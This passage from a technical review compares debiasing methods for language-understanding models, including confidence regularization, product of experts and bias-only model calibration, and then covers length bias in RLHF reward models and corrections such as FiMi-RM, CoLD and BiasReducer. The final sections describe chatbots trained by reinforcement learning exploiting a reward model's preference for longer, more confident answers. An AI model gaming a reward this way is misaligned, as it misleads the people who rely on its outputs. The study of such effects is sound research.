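The gain from distillation alone is harder to explain, because the teacher is an ordinary BERT that relies on word overlap. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) tested ordinary training and several debiasing methods on MNLI and Quora question pairs, each with and without distillation. Distillation improved accuracy on ordinary data but changed out-of-distribution accuracy by no more than about a point. They suggest that a student can pick up additional spurious cues from a teacher that is still partly biased.

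Their models varied in size and their results average over several methods, so they do not directly replicate the ablation. Still, a gain of 3.3 points is small compared with the differences between ordinary BERT models on HANS, and Utama and colleagues give no standard deviations for the ablation, so some of the gain may be chance.

### Calibration

Since the method lowers a model's certainty, it should affect calibration, which is how closely the model's predicted probabilities match its accuracy. Utama and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error, where lower values are better. To calculate it, predictions are grouped by the probability of the chosen label, and the gaps between average probability and accuracy in each group are averaged, with larger groups given more weight.

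| Method | MNLI, familiar genres | MNLI, unfamiliar genres |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Product of experts | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Learned-mixin +H | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Confidence regularization | 5.4 | 5.6 |

Confidence regularization reduced the error by more than a third. The flattening probably caused this improvement, since Cheng and colleagues found that distillation alone tends to make models more confident.

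Calibration can improve here without any improvement in reasoning. Fine-tuned BERT models are usually too confident, so almost any method that lowers their confidence by a suitable amount will reduce calibration error. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a trained model's scores by one number fitted on held-out data, does this without changing any answer. *Mind the Trade-off* does not compare its method against temperature scaling.

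On HANS pairs where the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise but is not entailed by it, ordinary BERT was nearly always wrong and very confident. After confidence regularization, the model was less certain on these pairs, and its more confident answers were more often correct. A user could therefore treat low confidence as a warning. But the paper does not report calibration error for HANS, so the size of this improvement is unknown.

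### Failure on Quora question pairs

Confidence regularization helped much less with paraphrase identification. Utama and colleagues trained BERT on Quora Question Pairs, using the method to reduce the model's reliance on word overlap, and tested it on the Quora part of PAWS, whose pairs share most of their words.

| Method | Quora, duplicates | Quora, non-duplicates | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, non-duplicates |
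|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.4% | 92.5% | 96.9% | 9.8% |
| Learned-mixin +H | 77.5% | 91.9% | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| Product of experts | 80.8% | 93.5% | 71.0% | 49.9% |
| Confidence regularization | 85.0% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 19.8% |

Confidence regularization raised accuracy on PAWS non-duplicates only from 9.8% to 19.8%, so the model still called about four out of five of these pairs duplicates. The method also lowered ordinary accuracy, by 3.4 points on Quora's duplicates and 1.0 on its non-duplicates.

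The other two methods, the product and learned-mixin, gained about 40 points on PAWS non-duplicates but lost more than 25 on PAWS duplicates. Only part of this change comes from answering "non-duplicate" more often. A model that always gave the same answer would average 50% across the two PAWS columns. Ordinary training averages 53%, confidence regularization 55%, and the product and learned-mixin about 60% each. The product and learned-mixin therefore became somewhat better at distinguishing duplicates from non-duplicates, while confidence regularization barely improved.

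None of the models is good at the task. Because 31.3% of the pairs in this part of PAWS are paraphrases, always answering "non-duplicate" would score 69%. Overall accuracy is about 57% for the product of experts and about 42% for confidence regularization.

Example reweighting and product of experts both outperformed confidence regularization on PAWS non-duplicates in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, a follow-up from the same group. Ordinary BERT had an F1 score of 17.6, confidence regularization 30.9, reweighting 51.2 and product of experts 61.2. When the follow-up replaced the overlap-based bias-only model with a BERT trained on only 500 Quora pairs, reweighting and product of experts reached about 70. Confidence regularization reached only 33.1, so changing the bias-only model helped it little.

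Utama and colleagues describe their result on PAWS as a balance point, where any further gain in accuracy on non-duplicates would lower accuracy on duplicates. But they tested only one strength of flattening, so the result doesn't show where the best balance lies. Korakakis and colleagues later got more favorable results, with overall PAWS accuracy rising from 33.8% to 52.7%.

### The share of biased examples

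To explain the losses on Quora, Utama and colleagues measured how much of the training data a bias-only model could classify correctly from overlap features. The model classified almost 80% of the Quora pairs correctly, and it gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 in 53% of all Quora pairs. In MNLI, the bias-only model did so for only 12% of pairs.

The method therefore flattens most of the Quora targets heavily. With two labels, a teacher's prediction of 0.99 becomes 0.71 when β is 0.8 and 0.56 when β is 0.95. Many targets are so close to 0.5 that they hardly distinguish duplicates from non-duplicates. This may leave the main model with too little to learn from, which could explain why accuracy on ordinary duplicates fell.

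It does not fully explain the result on PAWS, since targets close to 0.5 should also weaken the link between word overlap and "duplicate". But even a weak link determines the answer when no other feature counts against it. If the target for a pair with high overlap is 0.56 for "duplicate", a model that matches it exactly will still answer "duplicate". To answer "not duplicate" on PAWS, the model must have learned to use word order, and few Quora examples teach this. Zhang and colleagues counted only about 200 pairs, out of some 400,000 in the Quora data, that have identical words but are not paraphrases.

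If the teacher has not learned the exceptions to the bias, the main model copies its wrong answers almost unchanged. Product of experts trains on the true labels and gives the largest gradients to the pairs on which the bias-only model is confidently wrong, so it learns more from the few exceptions. This advantage matters less on MNLI, where the overlap model leaves many more examples unsolved.

### Adding PAWS pairs to the training data

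If the method lacks exceptions to learn from, adding some should help. Utama and colleagues set aside 2,500 PAWS pairs for training and used the other 10,000 or so as a test set. They trained on the Quora data with between 0 and 2,500 of the PAWS training pairs added.

As more pairs were added, ordinary BERT slowly improved on PAWS non-duplicates and lost some accuracy on duplicates. Product of experts exaggerated both changes, reaching 93% on non-duplicates but falling to about 40% on duplicates. Confidence regularization did best with all 2,500 pairs, reaching 77.05% overall, compared with 71.63% for ordinary training.

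With 31.3% duplicates in the data, the product's 93% accuracy on non-duplicates and 40% on duplicates give an overall accuracy of about 76%, only slightly below confidence regularization's. Their errors are distributed differently, since the product misclassified most of the true duplicates. Ordinary BERT's overall accuracy of 71.63% is only about 3 points better than always answering "non-duplicate".

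Utama and colleagues present this experiment as a test of the ratio of biased to unbiased examples. But the added pairs make up less than 1% of the combined training data, so they hardly change the share of Quora pairs that the bias-only model solves, and most of the targets were as flat as before. The number of training pairs in which word order decides the label, however, rose from a few hundred to thousands. The result suggests that confidence regularization can work on heavily biased data if there are enough exceptions to learn from, even if they are a tiny fraction of the data.

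These pairs also came from the same source as the test set, so the experiment does not show that other kinds of exception would help as much. Zhang and colleagues' results with ordinary training suggest that debiasing may be unnecessary when more such pairs are available.

### Whether the method needs tuning

*Mind the Trade-off* presents the absence of hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) as an advantage, because most out-of-distribution tests have no development set for tuning them. The formula has no setting like the entropy penalty's λ or the focal loss's γ. But product of experts has none either, so this is an advantage mainly over learned-mixin, which ran at a default penalty strength in these experiments because there was no separate data for tuning it.

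Because the method has no strength setting, users also can't adjust how much it flattens the targets without changing the formula, the teacher or the bias-only model. The exponent 1 − β worked well on MNLI but poorly on Quora. It could just as well be 1 − β/2, which would flatten the targets less, or (1 − β)², which would flatten them more.

The bias-only model indirectly controls the strength of the regularization. If that model gave contradiction 0.70 instead of 0.90 in the worked example, the target would be 0.54 instead of 0.40, even though the predicted label would be the same. Its architecture, features and training time all affect these probabilities, and Xiong and colleagues found that the usual overlap model is overconfident while the hypothesis-only model is underconfident. The teacher's confidence also affects the strength, as the 0.90 and 0.99 columns show, and this confidence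 typically grows with longer training.

The follow-up paper, *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, reports a search over 20 combinations of sample size and training length for the bias-only BERT. The goal was a model that was right on 60% to 70% of the training examples it had not seen and gave its chosen label a probability above 0.9 on more than 90% of them. The chosen settings were 2,000 examples and three passes over them for MNLI, and 500 examples and four passes for Quora.

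These choices relied only on the training data, so the method still needs no examples of the failure it is meant to prevent. This is an advantage over learned-mixin, which needs such examples to find its best penalty strength. But the accuracy and confidence targets are themselves settings, and researchers cannot tell from training data alone whether these targets lower the model's confidence by the right amount for a particular cue.

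## Choosing and calibrating the bias-only model

All of these methods use the bias-only model's probabilities to determine what the main model should learn, so results depend heavily on the choice of bias-only model. A model that captures too little leaves the bias in place, while one that captures too much steers the main model away from the task itself. Calibration also matters, because a bias-only model can predict the right labels but give them probabilities that are far too high or too low.

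### Three bias-only models on HANS

He and colleagues ran DRiFt, their version of product of experts, with three different bias-only models. The first was the BERT classifier that receives only the hypothesis. The second was a bag-of-words classifier, which adds up the word vectors in each sentence and compares the two sums, so it ignores word order. The third used handcrafted features: the words the two sentences share, the words found only in the hypothesis, the degree of overlap, the presence of "not" or "n't", and the difference in length.

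On HANS, the handcrafted model answered "entailment" for every pair, so its F1 score for non-entailed pairs was 0. The other two models averaged 29 (bag of words) and 35 (hypothesis only). The table shows how each affected the main models. Each cell gives the F1 score for non-entailed pairs, averaged over the three template types, followed by overall accuracy, estimated from the F1 scores.

| Main model | Ordinary training | DRiFt, hypothesis only | DRiFt, bag of words | DRiFt, handcrafted |
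|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 / 52% | 48 / 67% | 48 / 65% | 58 / 69% |
| DA | 0 / 50% | 5 / 51% | 9 / 50% | 40 / 52% |
| ESIM | 4 / 50% | 19 / 53% | 19 / 51% | 36 / 53% |

The handcrafted model gave all three main models their best F1 scores. He et al. attribute this to the handcrafted model's complete failure on HANS, which suggests that it captures the overlap bias and little else that would help on that dataset.

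The results are less favorable on overall accuracy. For BERT, the handcrafted model leads the hypothesis-only model by only about 2 points, less than the usual variation between training runs on HANS. DA and ESIM, the two older networks, stayed close to 50% with every bias-only model. They stopped answering "entailment" every time, but they hardly learned to distinguish entailment from non-entailment. DA couldn't have done so on many of the pairs because it ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "The doctors visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctors".

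Results from *Learning from others' mistakes* fit the same pattern. TinyBERT, its bias-only model, got only 0.4% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right, and training BERT with it in a product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on those pairs from 27% to 56%. On MNLI's hard subset, TinyBERT still scored 46.7%, well above chance, and BERT's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 76.5% with the same training.

A bias-only model can include the right features and still be of little use. He et al. also tested on MNLI pairs padded with negations such as "false is not true". The handcrafted model has a feature for negation, but its scores on these pairs were not much lower than on ordinary data. DRiFt with this model raised BERT's F1 score for the padded entailments only from 2.4 to 4.3. They suggest that the padding also disrupts models in ways unrelated to the bias.

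Checking whether the bias-only model fails on a test set is an easy way to judge whether the model suits that test. But this check requires a test set on which the cue fails, and researchers often don't have one.

### A bias-only model that learns too much

The bag-of-words classifier is the most accurate of the three on ordinary data, with 81.2% on SNLI and 66.1% on MNLI. The handcrafted model scores 76.7% and 65.4%. Much of what these two models learn is useful for the task, and DRiFt discourages the main model from learning it. The next table shows the main model's accuracy on ordinary data when it is trained with DRiFt and when it is trained without the pairs that the bias-only model classifies correctly.

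| Dataset | Main model | Ordinary training | DRiFt, bag of words | DRiFt, handcrafted | Deletion, bag of words | Deletion, handcrafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | BERT | 90.8% | 84.7% | 86.5% | 35.8% | 46.3% |
| SNLI | DA | 85.3% | 62.6% | 75.0% | 27.1% | 37.2% |
| SNLI | ESIM | 88.0% | 62.3% | 79.2% | 22.2% | 38.1% |
| MNLI | BERT | 84.5% | 82.1% | 81.7% | 54.9% | 51.7% |
| MNLI | DA | 72.2% | 56.3% | 58.8% | 26.8% | 34.6% |
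| MNLI | ESIM | 78.1% | 68.8% | 68.9% | 27.1% | 37.4% |

When the bias-only model was a bag-of-words model, ESIM's accuracy on SNLI fell by almost 26 points, compared with less than 2 points when the bias-only model received only the hypothesis. He and colleagues explain that a bag of words can't represent a sentence's exact meaning but narrows down what it could mean, so the main model may discard useful information. DA is close to a bag-of-words model, so it has little else to learn. BERT lost only 6 points on SNLI, probably because it had learned enough about language in pretraining to classify most pairs in another way.

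Deletion did far more damage, and several scores are below the 33% expected from guessing. Deletion leaves only the pairs that the bias-only model got wrong, so the main model learns to avoid that model's answer. On SNLI's test set, always avoiding the bag-of-words classifier's answer would give at most 18.8% accuracy, and ESIM's 22.2% is close to that. The same reversal appears on HANS, where BERT answered "non-entailment" for nearly every pair after deletion with the bag-of-words or handcrafted model.

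These results show why a more accurate bias-only model is not necessarily better. Its accuracy on ordinary data comes from both the bias and legitimate knowledge, and no single number shows how much comes from each. Replacing TinyBERT with a larger model caused a more extreme version of the same problem and pushed BERT below chance on MNLI.

### A bias-only model that is too unsure

A bias-only model can also follow the cue almost perfectly but have little effect on training because its confidence is low. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* showed this with a label code inserted into MNLI hypotheses. After one pass over 5,000 examples, BERT was right on 93% of the test pairs where the code gave the correct label and 5% of those where it gave a wrong one. It was following the code, but it usually gave its chosen label a probability of only about 0.4.

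Suppose the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.4 when the code is right and about 0.3 when it is wrong. Example reweighting then gives those examples weights of 0.6 and 0.7, which barely changes the data. Product of experts is similarly close to ordinary training.

Three passes over 2,000 examples produced a model that followed the code about as closely but with much higher confidence. The paper therefore recommends an overconfident bias-only model. When nobody has identified the bias, it uses a BERT trained on a small sample as this model, and TinyBERT can serve the same purpose.

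### What miscalibration does to the main model

Xiong and colleagues argue that the bias-only model should be calibrated, meaning that the probability it gives each label should match how often that label is correct. Their theory covers a task with two equally common labels and assumes that the cue and the rest of the input are independent given the label.

It is easiest to follow in terms of odds. Under these assumptions, the true odds of a label are the odds given the cue multiplied by the odds given the rest of the input. Product of experts trains the main model to supply whatever the bias-only model leaves out, so the best main model has

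odds = (odds from the rest of the input) × (true odds given the cue) / (bias-only model's odds).

If the bias-only model is accurate, the last two terms cancel and the main model uses only the rest of the input. But suppose a cue indicates contradiction and is right 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1.

| Bias-only probability | Bias-only odds | When the main model answers "contradiction" |
|---|---|---|
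| 0.95 | 19 to 1 | Only if the other evidence favors it by more than 4.75 to 1 |
| 0.80 | 4 to 1 | If the other evidence favors it at all |
| 0.60 | 1.5 to 1 | Even if the other evidence is against it by up to 2.67 to 1 |

An overconfident bias-only model makes the main model over-correct, and an underconfident one leaves some of the bias in place. In both cases, the main model gets an example wrong only if the evidence in the rest of the input is too weak to outweigh the calibration error. If that evidence always favored one label by at least 9 to 1, neither error in the table would change any answers.

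Xiong and colleagues' first theorem generalizes this. It concerns how often the main model's answer matches the one that the rest of the input supports, among examples to which the bias-only model gives the same probability. Once the calibration error exceeds a threshold, the share of matches falls or stays the same as the error grows. The threshold is higher when the evidence in the rest of the input is always strong. Xiong and colleagues therefore expect calibration to matter more in language tasks, where people often disagree about the right label. In their tests on images, calibration gave inconsistent improvements.

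Their second theorem shows that, on ordinary data, the main model departs from the best possible answer exactly when the bias-only model gives that answer a higher probability than the full input justifies. Suppose the other evidence in the example favors contradiction by 3 to 1. Together with the cue, this makes the odds 12 to 1, or a probability of 0.92. If the bias-only model gives contradiction a probability of 0.95, the main model rejects it, even though the cue and the other evidence both support it. Reducing the bias-only model's overconfidence should therefore help on ordinary data as well as on data where the cue fails. Correcting an underconfident bias-only model hurts on ordinary data, because it removes more of a cue that is still useful there.

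In Clark and colleagues' Dependent dataset, the bias-only model was calibrated on average, but the product still over-corrected on the pairs where the planted digit was random. The first theorem rules out such cases by assuming that the cue's true reliability varies little among examples to which the bias-only model gives the same probability.

### Temperature scaling and Dirichlet calibration

Xiong and colleagues' method, MoCaD, adds a calibration step between training the bias-only model and training the main model. They tried two calibration methods.

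One calibration method was temperature scaling with a learned temperature. For example, dividing the bias-only model's scores by a temperature of 2 changes predicted probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 to about 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16.

Dirichlet calibration is more flexible. It takes the logarithms of the model's probabilities, multiplies them by a learned matrix W, adds a learned constant for each label and applies the softmax again:

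new probabilities = softmax(W · log B + c).

With three labels, W contains nine numbers, so the method can correct a model that is overconfident in one label and underconfident in another. Unlike temperature scaling, it can change which label has the highest probability. A penalty keeps the constants and the off-diagonal entries of W small to prevent overfitting. Xiong and colleagues left out the constants and fitted W by cross-validation on the training data.

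The table gives each bias-only model's expected calibration error, computed over the probabilities of all labels rather than just the predicted one.

| Bias-only model | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Dirichlet calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only, FEVER | 7.1 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Overlap features, MNLI | 9.8 | 7.7 | 4.5 |
| Hypothesis only, MNLI | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| BERT trained on 2,000 examples, MNLI | 7.4 | 3.1 | 1.5 |

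### Effect on debiasing

The next table gives BERT's accuracy with product of experts, averaged over five runs. Each cell shows accuracy on ordinary data first, then on the test set named in the row. The "pattern-based hard subset" contains MNLI pairs whose label differs from the one that phrases in the hypothesis usually indicate.

| Bias-only model and test set | Ordinary training | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Dirichlet calibration |
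|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only, FEVER-Symmetric | 87.1% / 56.5% | 84.0% / 62.0% | 82.0% / 63.3% | 87.1% / 65.9% |
| Overlap features, HANS | 84.2% / 61.2% | 82.8% / 68.1% | 83.9% / 69.1% | 84.1% / 70.7% |
| Hypothesis only, classifier-based hard subset | 84.2% / 76.8% | 83.2% / 79.4% | 82.9% / 79.6% | 82.7% / 79.4% |
| Hypothesis only, pattern-based hard subset | 84.2% / 72.6% | 83.2% / 76.8% | 82.9% / 77.4% | 82.7% / 77.6% |
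| BERT trained on 2,000 examples, HANS | 84.2% / 61.2% | 80.7% / 69.0% | 82.1% / 69.9% | 82.3% / 70.7% |

Dirichlet calibration helped most clearly on FEVER, where it added 3.9 points on the symmetric pairs and recovered all of the lost ordinary accuracy. The gains on HANS were 1 to 3 points, with standard deviations of 1 to 3.4. Calibration changed little on the hard subsets.

As the second theorem predicts, ordinary accuracy on MNLI rose with the two overconfident bias-only models (overlap features and the small-sample BERT) and fell slightly with the underconfident hypothesis-only model. In another test, ordinary accuracy rose as Xiong and colleagues raised the temperature by hand from 0.7 to 1.5. That result is weaker support for the theory, because a very high temperature makes the bias-only model's predictions uniform, which restores ordinary training whether or not the theory is right.

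The small-sample BERT also helps settle the disagreement about overconfidence. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* chose its settings to make this model very confident, but reducing that confidence improved both scores. The earlier finding shows only that a very unsure model is worse. Part of the gain from calibration may come from a slightly uneven comparison, however. Xiong and colleagues noticed that the main model improved on HANS sooner with calibration, so they evaluated the calibrated versions from the second-to-last pass over the data.

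Some of Dirichlet calibration's advantage probably has little to do with confidence. It raised the overlap model's accuracy from 54.8% to 69.9%, while the other bias-only models gained 0.2 to 2.1 points. Always answering "non-entailment" would be right for about 67% of MNLI, so the overlap model's figures probably count only two labels. The calibration may have mostly stopped that model from predicting entailment too often. Xiong and colleagues note that FEVER's labels are distributed differently in the training and development sets, which could explain the recovery in ordinary accuracy. This difference could also explain part of the gain on the symmetric pairs, since these are evenly split between "supports" and "refutes".

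Calibration also helped methods other than the product. Dirichlet calibration raised the accuracy of reweighting by 1/B(y) on FEVER-Symmetric from 60.8% to 63.8%. Learned-mixin also improved on FEVER, but its HANS accuracy fell from 65.5% to 62.7%. The theory doesn't cover learned-mixin because of its trainable gate.

### Should easy examples count for less?

Even a well-calibrated bias-only model shows only that an example can be solved from the cue, and the main model may be solving it without relying on the cue. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested how often the two models solve an example in the same way.

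Amirkhani and Pilehvar took MNLI and FEVER examples that the main model and the bias-only model both classified correctly, removed words from the input and observed how the predictions changed. If different words matter to the two models, the main model is not simply repeating the bias-only model. The two relied on clearly different parts of the input in about a third of the examples, and in close to half for FEVER with TinyBERT as the bias-only model. Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that reducing the weight of all these examples wastes training data.

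This is good evidence that the bias-only model poorly predicts what the main model does on a single example, but weaker evidence for restoring the examples' full weight. Debiasing works by making the cue uninformative across the whole training set, and an example that the main model solves properly still strengthens the link between the cue and the label. In the earlier case of 100 hypotheses with "no", 90 of them contradictions, debiased focal loss at γ = 2 reduces the contradictions to 9% of the total weight. Restoring a third of them to full weight would raise their share to 77%, and "no" would again strongly predict contradiction.

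Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023), in *Guide the Learner*, turned the finding into a training method. For each example, they estimate how much each word affects each model's prediction and compute the similarity, ρ, between the two sets of estimates. The loss is then roughly

ρ · (product-of-experts loss) + α · (1 − ρ) · (ordinary loss),

where α is a constant. If the two models rely on the same words, the example gets the usual debiasing. If they rely on different words, training is closer to ordinary. A further adjustment raises ρ towards 1 when the combined prediction is wrong, so the ordinary loss matters mainly on examples that the models together get right.

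The table gives averages over six runs. The third row adds a fixed share of the ordinary loss without considering similarity.

| Training | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.7% | 62.9% | 85.2% | 56.5% |
| Product of experts, TinyBERT | 81.1% | 68.0% | 80.1% | 62.7% |
| Product plus ordinary loss, TinyBERT | 83.3% | 66.6% | 85.3% | 62.6% |
| Product plus ordinary loss, claim-only BERT | | | 86.1% | 65.2% |
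| Similarity-based loss | 82.8% | 68.1% | 85.5% | 67.0% |

The similarity-based method used TinyBERT for MNLI and a claim-only BERT for FEVER. On MNLI, it matched the plain product's HANS score and lost less ordinary accuracy. On FEVER, similarity added 1.8 points on the symmetric pairs, with a standard deviation of about 2. Replacing TinyBERT with the claim-only model had added 2.6 points, so the choice of bias-only model mattered at least as much as the new loss. Modarressi and colleagues chose the method's two settings from 24 combinations, and the best values for MNLI and FEVER were quite different.

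### Relying less on the bias-only model

*DBR* objects more generally to relying on bias-only models. People can identify only some of the biases in a dataset, and a main model that no longer uses those can turn to others. The paper suggests this as a reason debiasing brings limited gains. It also objects that existing methods don't show whether the main model relies less on superficial features.

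The paper's alternative is to hide likely shortcut words and train the main model to make similar predictions with and without them. An ordinary BERT first identifies the three words in each example that contribute most to the correct label. This method kept accuracy on MNLI at 84.5% and raised accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 68.6%. In the paper's comparison, example reweighting also reached 68.6% on HANS, but only 81.4% on MNLI.

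The method still includes a bias-only model, a small network that receives only the three chosen words. The more confident this network is, the more often training hides those words. It classified 97% of the MNLI examples correctly, which the paper treats as evidence that it measures shortcuts well. But the ordinary BERT had already trained on those examples and selected the words using the correct labels, so the selection itself reveals much of the label. The paper also acknowledges that the three words may be the ones that matter most to the meaning. In a product of experts, a bias-only model this accurate would leave the main model almost nothing to learn, but *DBR* uses it only to set how often the words are hidden.

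## Reward models with a length-only expert, and other tests on larger language models

Product of experts can also correct a reward model, a language model that scores a chatbot's answers during training. To build one, developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and train the model to give the preferred answer a higher score. They then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. If the reward model has learned to rely on a cue that merely correlates with people's choices, this training makes the cue more common in the chatbot's answers.

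The best-known cue is length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng et al., 2025) notes that annotators are told to choose informative answers, which tend to be longer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai et al., 2025) measured the effect on a test set where people preferred the longer answer in 58% of pairs. An ordinary reward model built on Gemma 2 9B agreed with people on 81% of the pairs where they preferred the longer answer, but on only 48% of the pairs where they preferred the shorter one. It therefore chose the longer answer in about 69% of all pairs, more often than people did.

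### A product of experts for preferences

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained a reward model together with a smaller one meant to capture length. An ordinary reward model r gives the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function. This is a classifier with two labels, so multiplying its prediction by that of a length expert s means adding the two differences in score:

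P(A preferred) = σ( [r(A) − r(B)] + [s(A) − s(B)] ).

Training minimizes −log P for the answer people chose. Suppose they chose the longer answer, and the length expert gives it a probability of 0.82 while the main expert gives it 0.62. The combined probability is 0.88, so the size of the gradient on the main expert's score difference falls from 0.38 to 0.12, just as it does for a classifier when the cue predicts the right label. Only the main expert scores answers during reinforcement learning.

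The paper's formula is slightly different because it adds the logarithms of the two rewards. This is impossible when a reward is negative, as some in the paper's results are. The version above is the usual product for paired preferences.

### Keeping the small expert to length

The length expert receives the whole prompt and answer, not a word count. Shen and colleagues used three means to steer it towards length.

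- It has 560 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for the main expert.
- It has a higher learning rate, because small models that learn fast tend to pick up simple patterns. The paper describes the rate as typically three times the main expert's, but the reported settings make it 1.6 times.
- Random noise added to its word vectors obscures what the words mean but leaves their number unchanged.

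Shen and colleagues train both experts on the combined loss, whereas Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues give the bias-only model its own loss. Nothing in the combined loss assigns length to one expert and content to the other, so the separation depends entirely on these three measures.

The reported accuracies suggest that the separation was incomplete. Always choosing the longer answer would be right for 58% of pairs in Zhao and colleagues' test set, which comes from the same collection of preferences. A bias-only expert with 560 million parameters scored 56.4%, about as expected from length alone. One with 7.1 billion parameters scored 66.7%, so it must have learned a lot about content. The bias-only experts in the paper's main accuracy comparison scored 66.6% and 66.7%, so they were probably the larger size.

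### Accuracy and answer length

Reward accuracy hardly changed. With BLOOMZ as the main expert, it rose from 66.9% to 67.1% with the product and to 67.5% when the bias-only expert's input also contained noise. (The table labels these rows "w/o", but this seems to be a mistake for "with", since a model trained without the product would have no bias-only expert.) Without figures for variation between runs, the 0.6-point gain is weak evidence that the reward model judges answers better.

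The effect on length is clearer. Shen and colleagues trained three language models with each reward model. The table gives the average lengths of the language models' answers to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The lengths are probably in characters, since the answers had a limit of 512 tokens.

| Language model | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reward model | Product of experts |
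|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 502 | 513 | 507 |
| LLaMA | 468 | 503 | 485 |
| Alpaca | 513 | 689 | 586 |

The product removed 51% to 59% of the growth in length on the first set of prompts and 55% to 70% on a second set. It also lowered the rank correlation between reward and length, from 0.39 to 0.24 for BLOOMZ but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for LLaMA.

Human judges preferred the Alpaca model trained with the product to the one trained with an ordinary reward model, with a win rate of 57.5% when ties count as half. With GPT-4 as the judge, the win rate was 59.6%. The paper also states that the preferred model's answers earn higher rewards, but the average reward fell in 19 of the 30 comparisons reported. The rewards are weak evidence of quality either way, because several of the reward models used for scoring favor long answers themselves.

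### Later methods that model length explicitly

Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem of an expert that learns too much by giving their bias model only the answer's length. Their method, FiMi-RM, starts from an ordinary reward model. A small network then learns to predict the reward from length, and the reward model trains on the usual preference loss plus a penalty, |ρ(r, r̂)|, where r is the reward, r̂ is the small network's prediction, and ρ is their correlation. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps so that the network can track any remaining length bias.

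In the fitted curve, reward rises almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattens and sometimes falls slightly. A constant penalty per token would therefore correct long answers too much or short ones too little.

The next table compares the method with ordinary reward models. For the last two columns, a language model wrote eight answers, the reward model picked one, and GPT-4 compared it with a reference. The win rate is adjusted for GPT-4's own preference for longer answers.

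| Base model | Reward model | All pairs | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred | Win rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.3% | 148 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% | 125 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% | 62.9% | 179 |
| Gemma 2 9B | FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 66.7% | 123 |

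Overall accuracy barely changes because the gains on one kind of pair offset the losses on the other. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) finds the same trade-off in two older length corrections. The higher win rates are better evidence that the chosen answers improved. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people may have good reasons to prefer detail, in which case a correlation of zero is the wrong target. They did not compare FiMi-RM with Shen and colleagues' method.

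Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, did make that comparison, using reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. CoLD also feeds noisy input to a bias estimator, but its training directly rewards a correlation between the estimator's output and length and penalizes one between the reward and length. The final score is

r* = σ(b) · (r − c) − α · length,

where r is the reward model's score, b is the estimator's output, and c and α are constants. Unlike a bias-only model, the estimator stays in use after training.

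For each problem, a language model wrote 16 solutions and the reward model chose one. The table gives accuracy and solution length, averaged over two mathematics test sets.

| Model writing the solutions | Ordinary reward model | Length penalty | Shen and colleagues' method | CoLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 57.9% / 440 | 58.2% / 398 | 59.2% / 369 | 61.5% / 258 |
| MetaMath-Mistral 7B | 48.2% / 445 | 48.4% / 381 | 46.3% / 391 | 49.3% / 308 |
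| MuggleMath 13B | 44.8% / 350 | 44.7% / 328 | 43.9% / 320 | 45.9% / 276 |

Shen and colleagues' method shortened the chosen solutions for all three models but raised accuracy for only one. CoLD did better on both measures with every model, though its accuracy gains were only about a point for the two smaller ones. Shen and colleagues designed their method for whole chatbot answers, so this test used it outside its original setting.

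Other recent work corrects a reward model that already exists. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, change only its last layer, a list of weights w that turns the model's representation of an answer into a score. For an attribute such as length, they estimate the direction C in which the representation varies with that attribute, then reduce the weights along it:

w′ = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C.

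When λ is 1, the new weights remove that direction's effect entirely. λ is chosen so that accuracy on held-out preference data falls by no more than a fixed amount. Editing for several attributes at once raised average accuracy over five reward models on RM-Bench-Hard from 52.5% to 60.8%, compared with 56.8% for additional training with an existing debiasing method. The better answer in RM-Bench-Hard is always the less stylish one, so over-correction can raise the score, as it can on the hard subsets of SNLI and MNLI.

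### When a length correction shifts the bias

Penalizing length can make answers worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning, with a fixed penalty per token subtracted from the reward. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, but accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the confidence the model expressed in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Reinforcement learning without the penalty had no such effect. Confidence probably rose because hedging takes words and reward models score confident answers higher, so a model penalized for length drops the hedges first.

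They also tested a published correction that fits a curve to reward against length and subtracts it. Across all answers, the average correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. This average conceals another case of over-correction. Among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favored shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before the correction.

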